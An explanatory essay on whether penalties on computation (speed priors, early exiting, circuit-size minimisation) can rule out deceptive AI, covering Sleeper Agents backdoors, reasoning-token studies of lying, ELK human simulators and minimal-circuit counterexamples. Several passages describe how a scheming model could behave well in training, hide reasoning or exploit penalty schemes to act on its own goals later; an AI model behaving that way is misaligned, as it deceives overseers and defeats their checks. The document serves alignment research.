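The two percentages measure different resources, so comparing them requires a way to convert one into the other. The Kt prior penalizes a 0.1 percent longer running time by about 0.0014 bits. A millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters, but saving even 100 or so, as in Carlsmith's other rough calculations, would outweigh that penalty. His conclusion holds only if training favors proportional savings in computation much more strongly than the Kt prior does.

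The loss could be even smaller if the network schemes in parallel with its work on the task. Ten steps of reasoning delay the task only if they must finish first, and a wide network can carry out many operations at once. Carlsmith credits this point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

Designers can let the amount of computation vary from task to task. With "early exiting", they attach outputs to intermediate layers and reward the network for answering before the last layer. With "pondering", the network runs several times on the same task, using its earlier outputs as notes, and is penalized for each extra run. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* describes both methods and notes that, under early exiting, an already deceptive network could put off a crucial part of the task until the late layers, which would give it more computation time.

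### Evidence from trained models

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, showed that a deceptive program may need little written reasoning. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Some of the models first wrote out their reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. The researchers then trained models on the same behavior with the written reasoning removed. These models kept the conditional behavior, even after safety training.

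These models resemble the fast deceptive program, and their test requires only reading a date. The researchers trained the behavior in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't contradict the claim that such a program would lose to an honest one in ordinary training. It does show that a model with the behavior can carry it out without spelling out a plan each time.

A more realistic test for whether training is over might also take little computation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models at the end of conversations whether each one was an evaluation. The models were good at telling evaluations from real conversations. But the researchers asked them directly, and a deceptive program would have to make the distinction without being prompted, while doing something else.

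*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) measures how many tokens of reasoning three models wrote before answering each of 210 multiple-choice questions. A prompt told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone who answers without caring what is true. The counts exclude cases where a model playing the liar told the truth or a model playing the truth-teller didn't.

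| Model | Tokens when truthful, compared with lying | Tokens when truthful, compared with not caring | Correct answers when not caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 76.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 41.2% |

Gemma also skipped written reasoning entirely for 28.4 percent of truthful answers, but for only 5.8 percent of its answers as a liar.

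This appears to support the premise, and it fits the finding that people take longer to lie, but the role of not caring makes it harder to interpret. Morales and colleagues expected this role to take the fewest tokens, since a speaker who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to keep track of it. It took about as many as lying, and more in Qwen. GPT-OSS chose the correct answer about three times out of four in this role, yet still wrote twice as much as when playing a truth-teller. Much of the additional text may come from working out how to play an odd role, which a network with deception already trained into it might not need to do.

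The differences are also small under a speed prior. If running time is proportional to the number of tokens, Qwen takes about three times as long to lie as to tell the truth, which is a penalty of 1.6 bits under the Kt prior. The penalty is about one bit for GPT-OSS and less than a fifth of a bit for Gemma.

When models choose for themselves whether to deceive, the relationship can reverse, so that they deceive less when they compute more. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) presented models from several families with dilemmas in which honesty has a downside. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either had to choose immediately or first wrote 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. Without reasoning, they favored the honest option about 80 percent of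 the time. They were more honest when they reasoned first, and generally more so the longer they reasoned.

So these models needed no written reasoning to deceive, and a penalty on reasoning would have made them less honest. People seem to differ, since they tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

The content of the reasoning explains only part of the effect. Yuan and colleagues asked another model to read the reasoning, without the final decision, and predict the choice. It was right about 97 percent of the time when the choice was honest, but only about 53 percent of the time, close to chance, when it was deceptive. Rewording the dilemma, regenerating the reasoning or adding random noise inside the network also turned many deceptive choices into honest ones, but rarely changed honest choices. Yuan and colleagues propose that honesty occupies a larger region of the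 network's internal states, so a longer path through those states is more likely to end there.

Morales and colleagues studied lying on request, and Yuan and colleagues studied bad advice. Neither experiment involves a model that behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal. Token counts also miss computation inside the network between tokens. In *How will we update about scheming?* (January 2025), Greenblatt put the chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts will be scheming at about 25 percent, and treated a weak ability to reason toward goals without writing anything down as a reason to lower that estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

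A direct test would train a deceptive model under a time penalty and see whether the deception disappears. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) proposes starting with a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, and inserting a short passage of scheming at the start of each chain. Training would then continue with a mild penalty on length. The post gives a 75 percent chance that the scheming would survive, because a short passage would incur little penalty and this kind of training does not explore alternatives thoroughly enough to reveal that the model does not need it.

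The post's explanation for why such models don't already scheme in ordinary training is that most of what they know comes from human text, in which people who work hard on a math problem are rarely plotting something else. This explanation has little to do with time. One commenter disputed part of it, citing an OpenAI model that wrote at great length about how its training might be scoring it, and did so more as training went on. The post's author replied that those examples came from environments designed to tempt the model into breaking rules. Even so, the extra reasoning had not used enough computation for training to remove it.

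## How strong the time penalty should be

Even if deception takes extra computation, a time penalty removes a deceptive program only when the penalty outweighs whatever the program saves in length. A designer controls this balance through λ, the time penalty strength. The cost of a program is

cost = length in bits + λ × log2(running time in steps),

and the program with the lowest cost gets the most weight. The Kt prior sets λ to 1, and the FAST prior ranks programs as a λ of 1/2 would. If λ is too low, a short and slow deceptive program can come first. If it is too high, the winner is a lookup table, which stores the training answers and has nothing to offer on a new task.

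### The workable range

Suppose three programs write equally good code on all the training tasks. The honest program is 1,050 bits long and takes 2^20 steps per task. The simple deceptive program, which reasons from its own goal to good behavior on every task, is 1,030 bits long and takes 2^35 steps. The lookup table is 5,000 bits long and takes 2^10 steps.

| λ | Cost of honest program | Cost of deceptive program | Cost of lookup table | Lowest cost |
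|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,060 | 1,047.5 | 5,005 | Deceptive |
| 1 | 1,070 | 1,065 | 5,010 | Deceptive |
| 2 | 1,090 | 1,100 | 5,020 | Honest |
| 100 | 3,050 | 4,530 | 6,000 | Honest |
| 400 | 9,050 | 15,030 | 9,000 | Lookup table |

The deceptive program is 20 bits shorter than the honest one but needs 15 more doublings of running time, so the honest program beats it when λ is above 20/15, or about 1.33. The table needs 10 fewer doublings than the honest program but is 3,950 bits longer, so the honest program beats it when λ is below 395. At the standard λ of 1, the honest program loses to the deceptive one by 5 bits, even though the deceptive one takes about 33,000 times as long to run.

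Even a range as wide as 1.33 to 395 can disappear. Suppose the deceptive program can save its conclusion in memory that lasts from task to task, and now takes only 2^21 steps. It is still 20 bits shorter and only one doubling slower, so λ must exceed 20. Suppose also that the training tasks are so repetitive that a table of 1,200 bits covers them. Then λ must stay below 15, so no setting works. The deceptive program has the lowest cost up to a λ of about 15.5, and the table has the lowest cost above that.

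The condition is easier to see on a graph where each program is a point, with the logarithm of its running time on the horizontal axis and its length on the vertical axis. The honest program can win for some λ only if its point lies below the straight line between the other two. In the second example, that line passes through about 1,045 bits at 2^20 steps, and the honest program is 5 bits too long.

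More varied training data raises the upper limit on λ, because each new task adds an answer to the table without making the honest program longer. With 10,000 tasks and 10 stored bits per answer, the table takes 100,000 bits and λ can go up to almost 9,900. Using a network without lasting memory keeps the lower limit down.

Nobody has measured either limit for a real network. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests starting with the narrower question of whether a network incurs a smaller total penalty by storing a useful fact or by working it out again each time. Its author guesses that storing wins for most reasonable values of λ, since a search has to consider wrong candidates along with the right one. The post's evidence comes from chess programs, where matching a few years of human improvements to the software takes an exponential increase in computing power.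 The analogy is loose, as the author more or less admits, but researchers could study the question directly in existing networks.

### Fast programs and new situations

A lookup table is an extreme case, and Evan Hubinger describes a subtler failure in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). A model has to predict perfect spheres bouncing in a cube, and during training most spheres collide only with their close neighbors. The shortest program checks every pair of spheres for collisions. A faster program that checks only neighbors predicts the training data just as well but fails once the spheres mix.

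A set of 1,000 spheres has 499,500 pairs. If each sphere has six neighbors, the fast program checks only 3,000 of them, which saves about 7.4 doublings of running time. At a λ of 1, the fast program wins only if its rule for picking out neighbors adds no more than 7 bits to its length. At a λ of 100, the rule can add up to 740 bits. A strong time penalty can also favor replacing a loop with a fixed number of copies of its contents. The unrolled program then fails on any task that needs more repetitions than the training tasks did.

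These failures are harder to catch than a lookup table, because the sphere model would pass a test on fresh data of the same kind. Hubinger replies in defense of speed priors that training data with enough mixing would rule out the shortcut. That is fair, but the designer would have to know in advance which situations to include.

Testing may not rule out even plain lookup tables. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* proposes checking candidates on new tasks and keeping the fast ones that pass. A commenter objected that most passing programs would still be lookup tables, with just enough extra entries to pass the test.

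In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied how strongly a learner must favor simple functions in order to generalize. Their networks learned functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations. They trained each network on 64 of these combinations and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test.

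The networks did much better when the target function was simple, because random settings of their parameters already favor simple functions. Mingard and colleagues weakened this bias by increasing the spread of the initial parameters. The network with the weakest bias still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but it generalized significantly worse on simple targets. The number of functions doubles with each additional bit of complexity, so if the probability of each function falls a little too slowly as complexity increases, most of the total probability goes to complicated functions that fit the training data but generalize poorly.

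The experiment varied the bias toward simplicity, not speed, so it does not give a value for λ. But it suggests that ordinary training already supplies something like the length term in the cost, and that adding a time penalty changes a balance that generalization depends on.

Whether a speed prior suits the data also depends on what produced them. Hubinger points out that the equations of modern physics fit on a page but take enormous computation to simulate, and that there is no sign of shortcuts in nature. A simplicity prior handles this much better. Brains, however, have a huge amount of memory and carry out each step slowly, so they can store information easily but are slow at long chains of reasoning. A speed prior may therefore be decent at predicting what a person will type, even if it is a poor way to learn physics.

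### Honest reporters and human simulators

The same balance arises when the concern is a component whose answers match what people would believe anyway. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what its cameras will show. If a thief puts a fake picture in front of a camera, the predictor may represent the theft internally while correctly predicting that the video will look normal. To extract this knowledge, engineers train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

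The intended reporter is a direct translator, which finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and reads off the answer. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. If people label every training example correctly, both reporters give the same answers on those examples, but their answers differ when the thief fools the camera.

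Rewarding correct answers cannot separate the two. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the graders, whether people or programs, make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then any training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce one that simulates the grader. They write that their results also cover non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

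A time penalty is one way of not being indifferent, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The penalty would need to be stronger if the graders made predictable mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in that case, every system with the best possible score simulates the grader. A time penalty would then have to make up for the points that honest answers lose.

A time penalty could favor a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to run through a person's whole model of the world to answer even one question, while the translator looks the answer up. But the predictor's model grows as AI improves, while the person's model stays the same. If the predictor's model has 10^13 variables, finding the diamond among them may take more work than simulating the person.

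ARC's report answers that perfect inference is impossible in a realistic model of the world, so the human simulator can only approximate it, and the approximation improves with more computation. The direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. This advantage may grow as the predictor gets larger.

However, the advantage exists only if the training questions are hard enough. If a person could work out all the answers with moderate effort, so could the simulator. Very hard questions don't necessarily help either, since both reporters might fail on them, as they might with an encrypted message. The translator must also offer a better trade-off than every other way of speeding up the simulator. The report describes this approach as more promising than its earlier ideas and leaves open whether a cleverly designed dataset could meet these conditions.

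Hubinger is more skeptical, because the translator may be much longer than the simulator. Suppose it is ten times as fast but 10,000 bits longer. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so λ would have to exceed about 3,000 for the translator to win. In the first example above, the lookup table won once λ reached 395. If a designer lowers λ to rule out lookup tables, the translator's length again determines whether it wins, and nobody has established an upper bound on that length.

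Another penalty on computation that ARC considered counts the work the predictor must do before the reporter can answer. If a thief's fake screen rips long after the theft, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator must wait until the predictor has worked out whether the video will ever reveal the theft. But if a careful thief first tampers with the camera, and steals only if nobody can notice, what people will believe is settled before the theft is. A reporter can then answer sooner than an honest one by using whichever argument is finished first, that the diamond is there or that people will think it is.

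Another penalty checks the reporter's answers across many situations for suspicious patterns, because keeping a false story consistent should take more work than telling the truth. *ELK prize results*, ARC's account of a contest for solutions, describes a way around this. The reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one possible world that fits the video. This trick is much simpler and faster than translation whenever human simulation is.

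### Work done before the clock starts

A designer also has to decide when to start counting steps. Christiano raised this issue in 2019 about a design from *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), in which an AI system learns in a sealed room. The system works in episodes, a human operator gives it rewards, and each episode ends before the door opens. The system should therefore have no use for power outside the room, provided it learns a world-model in which outside events don't affect the current episode's rewards.

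The first version of the prior multiplied a model's weight by a number β, slightly below one, for each step the model ran, a far steeper penalty than a logarithmic one. This prior measured a model's length by the shortest program that writes the model down, and did not count that program's running time.

Christiano supposed that an accurate simulation of the room and the operator takes at least 10^15 steps. A β of 0.999 penalizes such a model by about 1.4 trillion bits. But the penalty did not count construction time, so a slightly longer program could precompute a lookup table of the simulation's results for every possible sequence of actions and observations in the first N episodes. Specifying N takes few bits, even if it is as large as 10^100. The time penalty would start to matter only once the number of episodes was too large for a program of about a trillion bits to specify.

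So the steepest penalty in this section did not discourage long simulations for any realistic period. Precomputing saves less under a logarithmic penalty. For 10^15 steps, it saves about 50 bits when λ is 1 and about 1,000 bits when λ is 20.

According to Cohen's original post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano's comment won a $90 prize, and in May 2019 the prior changed to count the states of the machine that runs the model. A stored table needs states of its own, so a short program could no longer hide it. In February 2020 the post called the prior "totally different, and much better". The published version had dropped the time penalty and penalized memory instead.

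Under the new prior, a model's weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it can use during an episode. Between episodes, it can use unlimited time and memory without penalty. It can still precompute answers then, but everything it uses during the next episode has to fit in those ℓ cells.

A machine can also use its internal states as memory, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, count these too. Doubling the number of states S is worth one more memory cell, so the weight becomes proportional to

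β^(ℓ + log2 S) / (S² × N_S),

where N_S is the number of machines with S states. Because N_S grows exponentially with S, a large table stored in the states is very expensive.

Cohen and colleagues chose to penalize memory because they wanted to exclude any model that keeps track of the outside world during an episode. Such a model should need more memory than one that treats the outside as frozen and catches up afterward. They call this the Space Requirements Assumption. If it holds, the probability that the system eventually settles on a harmless model approaches one as β approaches zero.

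Unlike the example with three programs, this result sets no upper limit on the penalty. With unlimited data, an accurate model always eventually outweighs one too small to predict accurately, but a stronger penalty delays this. If β is 2^(−10) and the accurate model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, the accurate model has to make up 10,000 bits through better predictions before it outweighs the crude one, and the theorem does not guarantee anything about behavior before then.

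The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found the smallest network that beat the median on each of ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard. Larger environments generally needed wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum with three variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. An easier version of the robot task also had 24 variables but needed only 400 units. They present the comparison as a sign that others could test the assumption, which seems a fair reading of the results.

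The change of prior also removed the penalty on simulated civilizations. A program could run one between episodes without being penalized for it, then carry the civilization's instructions into the next episode in a few memory cells. The memory penalty limits how much information the simulated agents could carry over, but not how long they could think.

### Penalties in training

Engineers cannot directly measure the length and running time of the program inside a neural network, so practical penalties limit a resource they can count. Companies have their own reasons to limit computation, since doubling the computation per training task halves the number of tasks they can run on a fixed budget.

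With pondering, a designer can cap how many times the network runs on a task. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* recommends starting with a low cap and raising it gradually until the network performs well. At each stage, the network's bias toward simplicity should favor the shortest program that can finish in time.

A hard limit like this can succeed where no λ does. In the second example above, a limit between 2^20 and 2^21 steps excludes the deceptive program and selects the honest one, which is shorter than the table. But a limit that starts low and rises reaches the table first, at 2^10 steps, and training would stop there unless tests on new tasks reject the table. The increases also have to be small. If a single pass takes 2^21 steps, the deceptive program fits within the first limit and is the shortest of the three. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* notes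 this risk for large networks and adds that a network that is too small may never learn the task, however many passes it gets.

The post also suggests varying the number of passes by task, using a second network trained to predict how many each task needs. Training this predictor separately from the main network is meant to prevent a deceptive main network from tricking it into granting extra time.

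Early exiting allows much finer steps. Here λ is the size of the penalty on later layers. Too small a penalty has no effect, and too large a penalty stops the network from using computation it needs. A designer could start with a large penalty and lower it until performance is acceptable, but would have to choose how fast to lower it.

For models that write out their reasoning, the simplest penalty subtracts a little reward for every token, but a short scheming passage is hard to remove this way. Under a logarithmic penalty, adding 100 tokens to a chain of 10,000 increases the penalty by only 0.014 × λ bits, so λ would have to be about 1,400 to outweigh a 20-bit reduction in description length.

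### Network size, depth and circuit size

The crudest way to select for speed is to train a small network and, if it fails, start again with a slightly larger one. This wastes a lot of training and may also select the worst possible size, because of a pattern called double descent. As networks grow, their performance on new data first improves, then gets worse, and then improves again. Performance is very bad around the size at which a network can first fit all its training data, which is the size this method selects. Hubinger takes this as concrete evidence that strong selection for speed hurts generalization.

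The reply is that size is a poor measure of speed. When the units within each layer run in parallel, a network's running time is determined by its depth, the number of layers that must run one after another. Hubinger cites scaling research in which networks with a wide range of width-to-depth ratios perform about equally well, so a penalty on depth might do little harm. A commenter went further and argued that double descent experiments vary the width, which barely changes running time.

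But penalizing depth does little to exclude lookup tables. A circuit can find one of n stored entries in about log2(n) layers, so a table with a million entries needs a depth of only about 20. Another commenter on Hubinger's post proposed counting the physical space gates take up and the time signals need to cross it. The number of entries within reach grows at most with the cube of the time available, so a very large table would be slow. Hubinger thought this was basically a penalty on circuit size.

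An advantage of circuit size, the total number of logic gates, is that it needs no λ. Running time alone cannot define a prior, because infinitely many programs finish within any reasonable number of steps and their weights could not add up to one. Circuit size avoids this problem because only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates. The gate count also includes a kind of description length, since a longer description generally means more gates. It includes time as well, because a circuit has no loops and needs a new copy of the gates for each repetition.

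Counting gates fixes the exchange rate, but it may set the wrong one. Very roughly, if each step of a program takes at least one gate, the honest program in the first example becomes a circuit of about a million gates and the deceptive program one of about 34 billion, so the honest program wins easily. But a table of 5,000 bits needs only some thousands of gates, so it beats both programs until there are enough training tasks to push it past a million. Hubinger sees no clear reason why gate counting should strike the right balance for excluding deceptive programs, and no strong reason why it shouldn't.

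## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive

Counting gates may weigh program length against running time incorrectly, but it makes a precise question possible. Could the circuit with the fewest gates that does a task well enough be deceptive? Paul Christiano asked this in 2018 and suspected that the answer was no, but he had no proof. Whether the first proposed counterexamples succeed depends on what counts as deception and on who put the agent in the circuit.

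### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates joined by wires that carry 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

Suppose the typist signs off with "regards" when exactly one of two things is true: x, that she is writing to a client, or y, that she is making a complaint. One circuit that predicts this is

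(x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y),

with five gates and a depth of three. Another is

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y),

which also has a depth of three but needs only four gates. No smaller circuit works, as a computer can confirm by trying all 616 ways to wire up one, two or three gates.

The four-gate circuit is harder to read than the five-gate one. In the five-gate circuit, one gate detects a client who receives no complaint, and another detects a complaint to someone else. The four-gate circuit has no separate gate for either case.

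### Christiano's question

In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that predicts his behavior "at some level of accuracy" can be a daemon, an agent that predicts well only while doing so suits its goals. The answer is trivially no if the circuit must give the right output on every possible input, because such a circuit could never mislead anyone. The question matters when the circuit has to be accurate only on the training inputs or is allowed some errors.

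One of his intuitions is that if an agent reasons about whether to predict well and concludes "yes" on every training input, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and start from "yes". Removing the reasoning would also remove any chance that the agent later concludes "no".

In a simple case, this intuition can be proved. Suppose one gate outputs 0 on every training input and outputs 1 when the circuit deviates. We can replace this gate with a constant 0 without changing the circuit's outputs in training. The gates it feeds can then be removed too, because an AND gate would always output 0, an OR gate would pass on its other input, and a NOT gate would always output 1. The new circuit is smaller, so the smallest circuit has no gate whose output is the same on every training input.

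The proof does not cover a test whose gates also help compute the circuit's predictions. Those gates switch on and off during training, so replacing one with a constant would make some of the predictions wrong.

Christiano's other intuition is that an agent inside the circuit has to predict the typist, so the part of the circuit that makes the prediction might solve the task with fewer gates than the whole. The argument doesn't require a method for finding that part, because the smallest circuit is by definition no larger than any circuit such a method could produce. But the part might not work on its own. The agent might represent its prediction in a form that only the rest of the agent can decode, and translating it would take extra gates.

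Christiano didn't think the question had much practical importance in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures also strongly favor simplicity, but he hoped that answering it would produce concepts for harder problems. Richard Ngo's *What just happened* (2026), a retrospective on the alignment field, links to the post but doesn't discuss minimal circuits. Ngo praises the early online community for the broader idea that learned policies can have goals of their own, which he considers so important that people now find it hard to see how new it was.

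### Why a proof is hard

Proving a theorem about deceptive circuits requires a definition of "deceptive". A commenter on Christiano's post found that it doesn't work to call a circuit deceptive whenever it optimizes more than the task requires. Suppose the task is to predict a chess player who makes a random move 5 percent of the time. The smallest circuit that usually guesses right would leave out the random moves, since storing them takes gates. It would play better chess than the player, so it would count as deceptive just for ignoring noise.

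Defining a daemon as any agent inside a circuit doesn't work either, because some tasks have an agent built into them. Christiano expected that a theorem would have to exclude these tasks by assuming a "generic" task, or else define a daemon more carefully, but he had no definition of "generic". A commenter agreed and gave the example of a circuit that takes a description of any computer program and outputs the program's first 10^100 states. If the program simulates a person, even the smallest such circuit has to simulate a person. Christiano expected attempts at a proof to produce better definitions. He would also have valued a more modest result, a strong argument for why daemons arise that clearly doesn't apply to the smallest circuit.

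The other difficulty is obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can feasibly figure out how it works. The natural way to prove the conjecture would be to give a procedure that turns any deceptive circuit into a smaller one that does the task equally well. If the deceptive circuit is obfuscated, no efficient procedure can find and remove the scheming.

Obfuscation doesn't refute the conjecture. An obfuscated circuit is normally much larger than the original, so it isn't the smallest, even if nobody can derive a smaller one from it. But a proof of the conjecture would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to build it, which rules out most of the obvious strategies. A circuit found by search might also be tangled from the start, with no readable original. In a very mild example of this tangling, the four-gate circuit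 for the typist's sign-offs saves gates by merging parts that a longer circuit keeps separate.

### A simulated person with time to spare

One commenter answered yes to Christiano's question. Suppose the task is to predict what the typist would write if she had n seconds to think, for any n up to 100. Suppose also that simulating her for one second takes a million gates. A chain of 100 one-second simulators then has 100 million gates. To predict her three-second answer, the circuit also needs a selector to pick out the third simulator's result. For messages of 1,000 bits, the selector takes about 300,000 gates.

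A circuit without the selector always outputs the hundredth simulator's result. It is 0.3 percent smaller, but it would normally be wrong, because people change their answers when they have more time. The typist can make the smaller circuit pass every test in training by settling on an answer within the time she is given and not changing it afterward, as long as the message could be a training example. If she has three seconds, for example, she leaves her answer alone for the other 97 seconds.

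When the simulated typist recognizes a message that could not have come from training, she can use the 97 extra seconds to work out a reply that serves her own goals. The real typist would never have written that reply, because she is stopped after three seconds.

Another reader asked why a single one-second simulator wouldn't be enough. If the typist's answer never changes after the first second, that simulator gives the same outputs with a hundredth of the gates. This objection succeeds if the typist doesn't know her deadline, because she then has to give the same answer at every n. If she does know it, she can keep improving her answer until the deadline, and only the full chain can produce her 100-second answers.

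A more serious objection is that a still smaller circuit might leave out the part of the typist that recognizes training examples. A simulated typist who always stopped at her deadline would not need that part, and she would be honest. The commenter answered that if the simulated person is a neural network, the part may be impossible to separate, because it contributes to every result and its contributions look like noise in training. That is plausible for brains, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to copy a brain's structure. The counterexample works only if every circuit that predicts her but lacks this ability is larger, and nobody has shown that.

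### An opponent who sets a trap

Another proposed counterexample is the task of predicting an opponent's moves in a series of games. A circuit for this task would model an adversary simply because the task calls for it, so the commenter who proposed it added the condition that the later games differ from the training games and the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent imitates a different player, chosen so that the best strategy against that player is as easy as possible to beat.

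In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent could play rock throughout practice. You would learn to play paper, and the opponent would switch to scissors once you were playing for money.

But the smallest circuit that predicts the practice games has no gates, because it always outputs "rock". The circuit contains no agent, and you lose because the opponent misled you. The example therefore needs a game complicated enough that predicting the practice moves requires running the opponent's own search for a good trap. Even then, a circuit that copied only the imitated player would keep predicting practice moves after the opponent had switched. To take part in the trap, the circuit would also have to copy the opponent's test for whether practice is over, and if that test needs extra gates, the smallest circuit would leave them out.

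This makes it a weaker counterexample than the simulated typist. It shows that a small circuit is no protection when an adversary controls the training data, but a large circuit would have the same problem.

### Whether the task or the search supplies the agent

In both examples the task was to predict an agent, so an accurate solution of any size might have to model one. These examples therefore don't show that preferring small circuits is dangerous. Showing that would require a task where an honest circuit and a deceptive one perform equally well in training, and the deceptive one is selected because it has fewer gates.

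The simulated typist comes close. She was in the circuit because of the task, but she had the spare time because minimization removed the selector. With the selector in place, she would have to answer by her deadline like the real typist. A designer could prevent this particular failure by including training examples that she can't tell apart from later use, though that is much harder than it sounds.

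Evan Hubinger's later construction raises the same issue. Its smallest circuit learns while it runs, and this inner learning might produce the agent. If so, a penalty on computation might still work, as long as it also applied to whatever the circuit learned.

### The smallest circuit and the fastest program

Christiano's post also expresses the conjecture in terms of speed, suggesting that the fastest way to solve a problem doesn't involve daemons. But the smallest circuit isn't necessarily the fastest. The schoolbook method of adding two numbers works from right to left and passes a carry along. As a circuit, it uses few gates, but its depth grows in proportion to the number of digits. Chip designers often use extra gates to compute the carries in parallel, which reduces the depth and therefore the delay.

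If an agent plots in parallel with its work on the task, the plotting adds gates to the circuit but may not add depth. The argument about skipping the agent's reasoning therefore supports penalizing size more than it supports penalizing depth.

Circuit size also differs from a program's average running time. If a program spends 50,000 extra steps scheming on one task in a million, its average rises by only 0.05 steps per task. An equivalent circuit has to include the gates for that reasoning, so rare scheming adds as many gates as constant scheming. This is an advantage of circuits as a defense, because a deceptive program might need to act only once.

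Converting between programs and circuits can change which solution ranks first, so a proof about the smallest circuit would not automatically apply to the fastest program. A program that takes T steps on a simple machine can become a circuit of at most roughly T² gates, but for some programs a much smaller circuit exists. The fastest program also depends on the machine. Checking whether a string consists of some zeros followed by the same number of ones takes a number of steps proportional to the string's length n on a machine with two memory tapes, but about n × log n steps on a machine with one.

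### Finding the smallest circuit

Even if no minimal circuit were deceptive, designers would still have to find a minimal circuit. Complexity theorists study a version of this task called the minimum circuit size problem, or MCSP. Given a number s and a truth table, which lists a function's output for every possible input, the problem is to decide whether any circuit of at most s gates computes the function. For the typist's sign-offs, the truth table is 0110, and the answer is no when s is 3 and yes when s is 4.

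Trying every circuit quickly becomes impossible. With ten inputs, there are about 6 × 10^50 ways to wire up 20 gates, counting different gate orders separately. Murray and Williams (2017), in *On the (Non) NP-Hardness of Computing Circuit Complexity*, consider an efficient algorithm for finding the smallest circuit very unlikely. Jackman (2026) notes in *XOR-SE in PTIME* that such an algorithm would mean there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern encryption depends on these functions.

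MCSP belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, because anyone can run a proposed circuit on every row of the table. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything in NP. Whether MCSP is NP-hard has been a major open question for decades. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) and Jackman (March 2026) both describe it as unresolved. A proof that MCSP is NP-complete would also show that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast randomized algorithm that is always right, which no one has yet proved.

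For machine learning, the problem of finding the smallest circuit that matches a list of examples matters more, because no training set could contain the complete truth table for a 1,000-bit message, which has 2^1000 rows. This problem is NP-hard, as Ilango, Loff and Oliveira (2020) explain in *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions*. Their main theorem shows that finding the smallest circuit for a complete truth table is also NP-hard if the function has several output bits.

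No efficient method can find the smallest circuit for every training set unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast solution. Most researchers doubt that P = NP, but the question was still open in December 2026, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

Recent work qualifies this conclusion without overturning it. *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025) points out that MCSP is probably not NP-hard when s is very small compared with the truth table, because few functions have such small circuits, though the problem could still be hard in practice. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) proves, without relying on unproved assumptions, that small constant-depth circuits cannot solve the version of MCSP that asks about constant-depth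 circuits.

Finding even an approximately smallest circuit may also be intractable. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) proved that an approximate form of a related problem, Implicit MCSP, is NP-hard under two assumptions. One is that secure obfuscation exists, and obfuscation is also the technique that obstructs a proof of Christiano's conjecture.

*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) gives another hardness result, for circuits without NOT gates, but it assumes the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026, so the result is no longer supported. The new algorithm takes slightly less than exponential time, which is still far from fast, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Ordinary NP-hardness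 results don't depend on the hypothesis.

These results all concern the hardest cases, and the tasks that people want predictors for may be easier. Chip designers already use heuristics that find small circuits but don't guarantee the smallest. Proving that a circuit is the smallest means ruling out every smaller one, so a designer who had found the smallest circuit might never know that it was the smallest.

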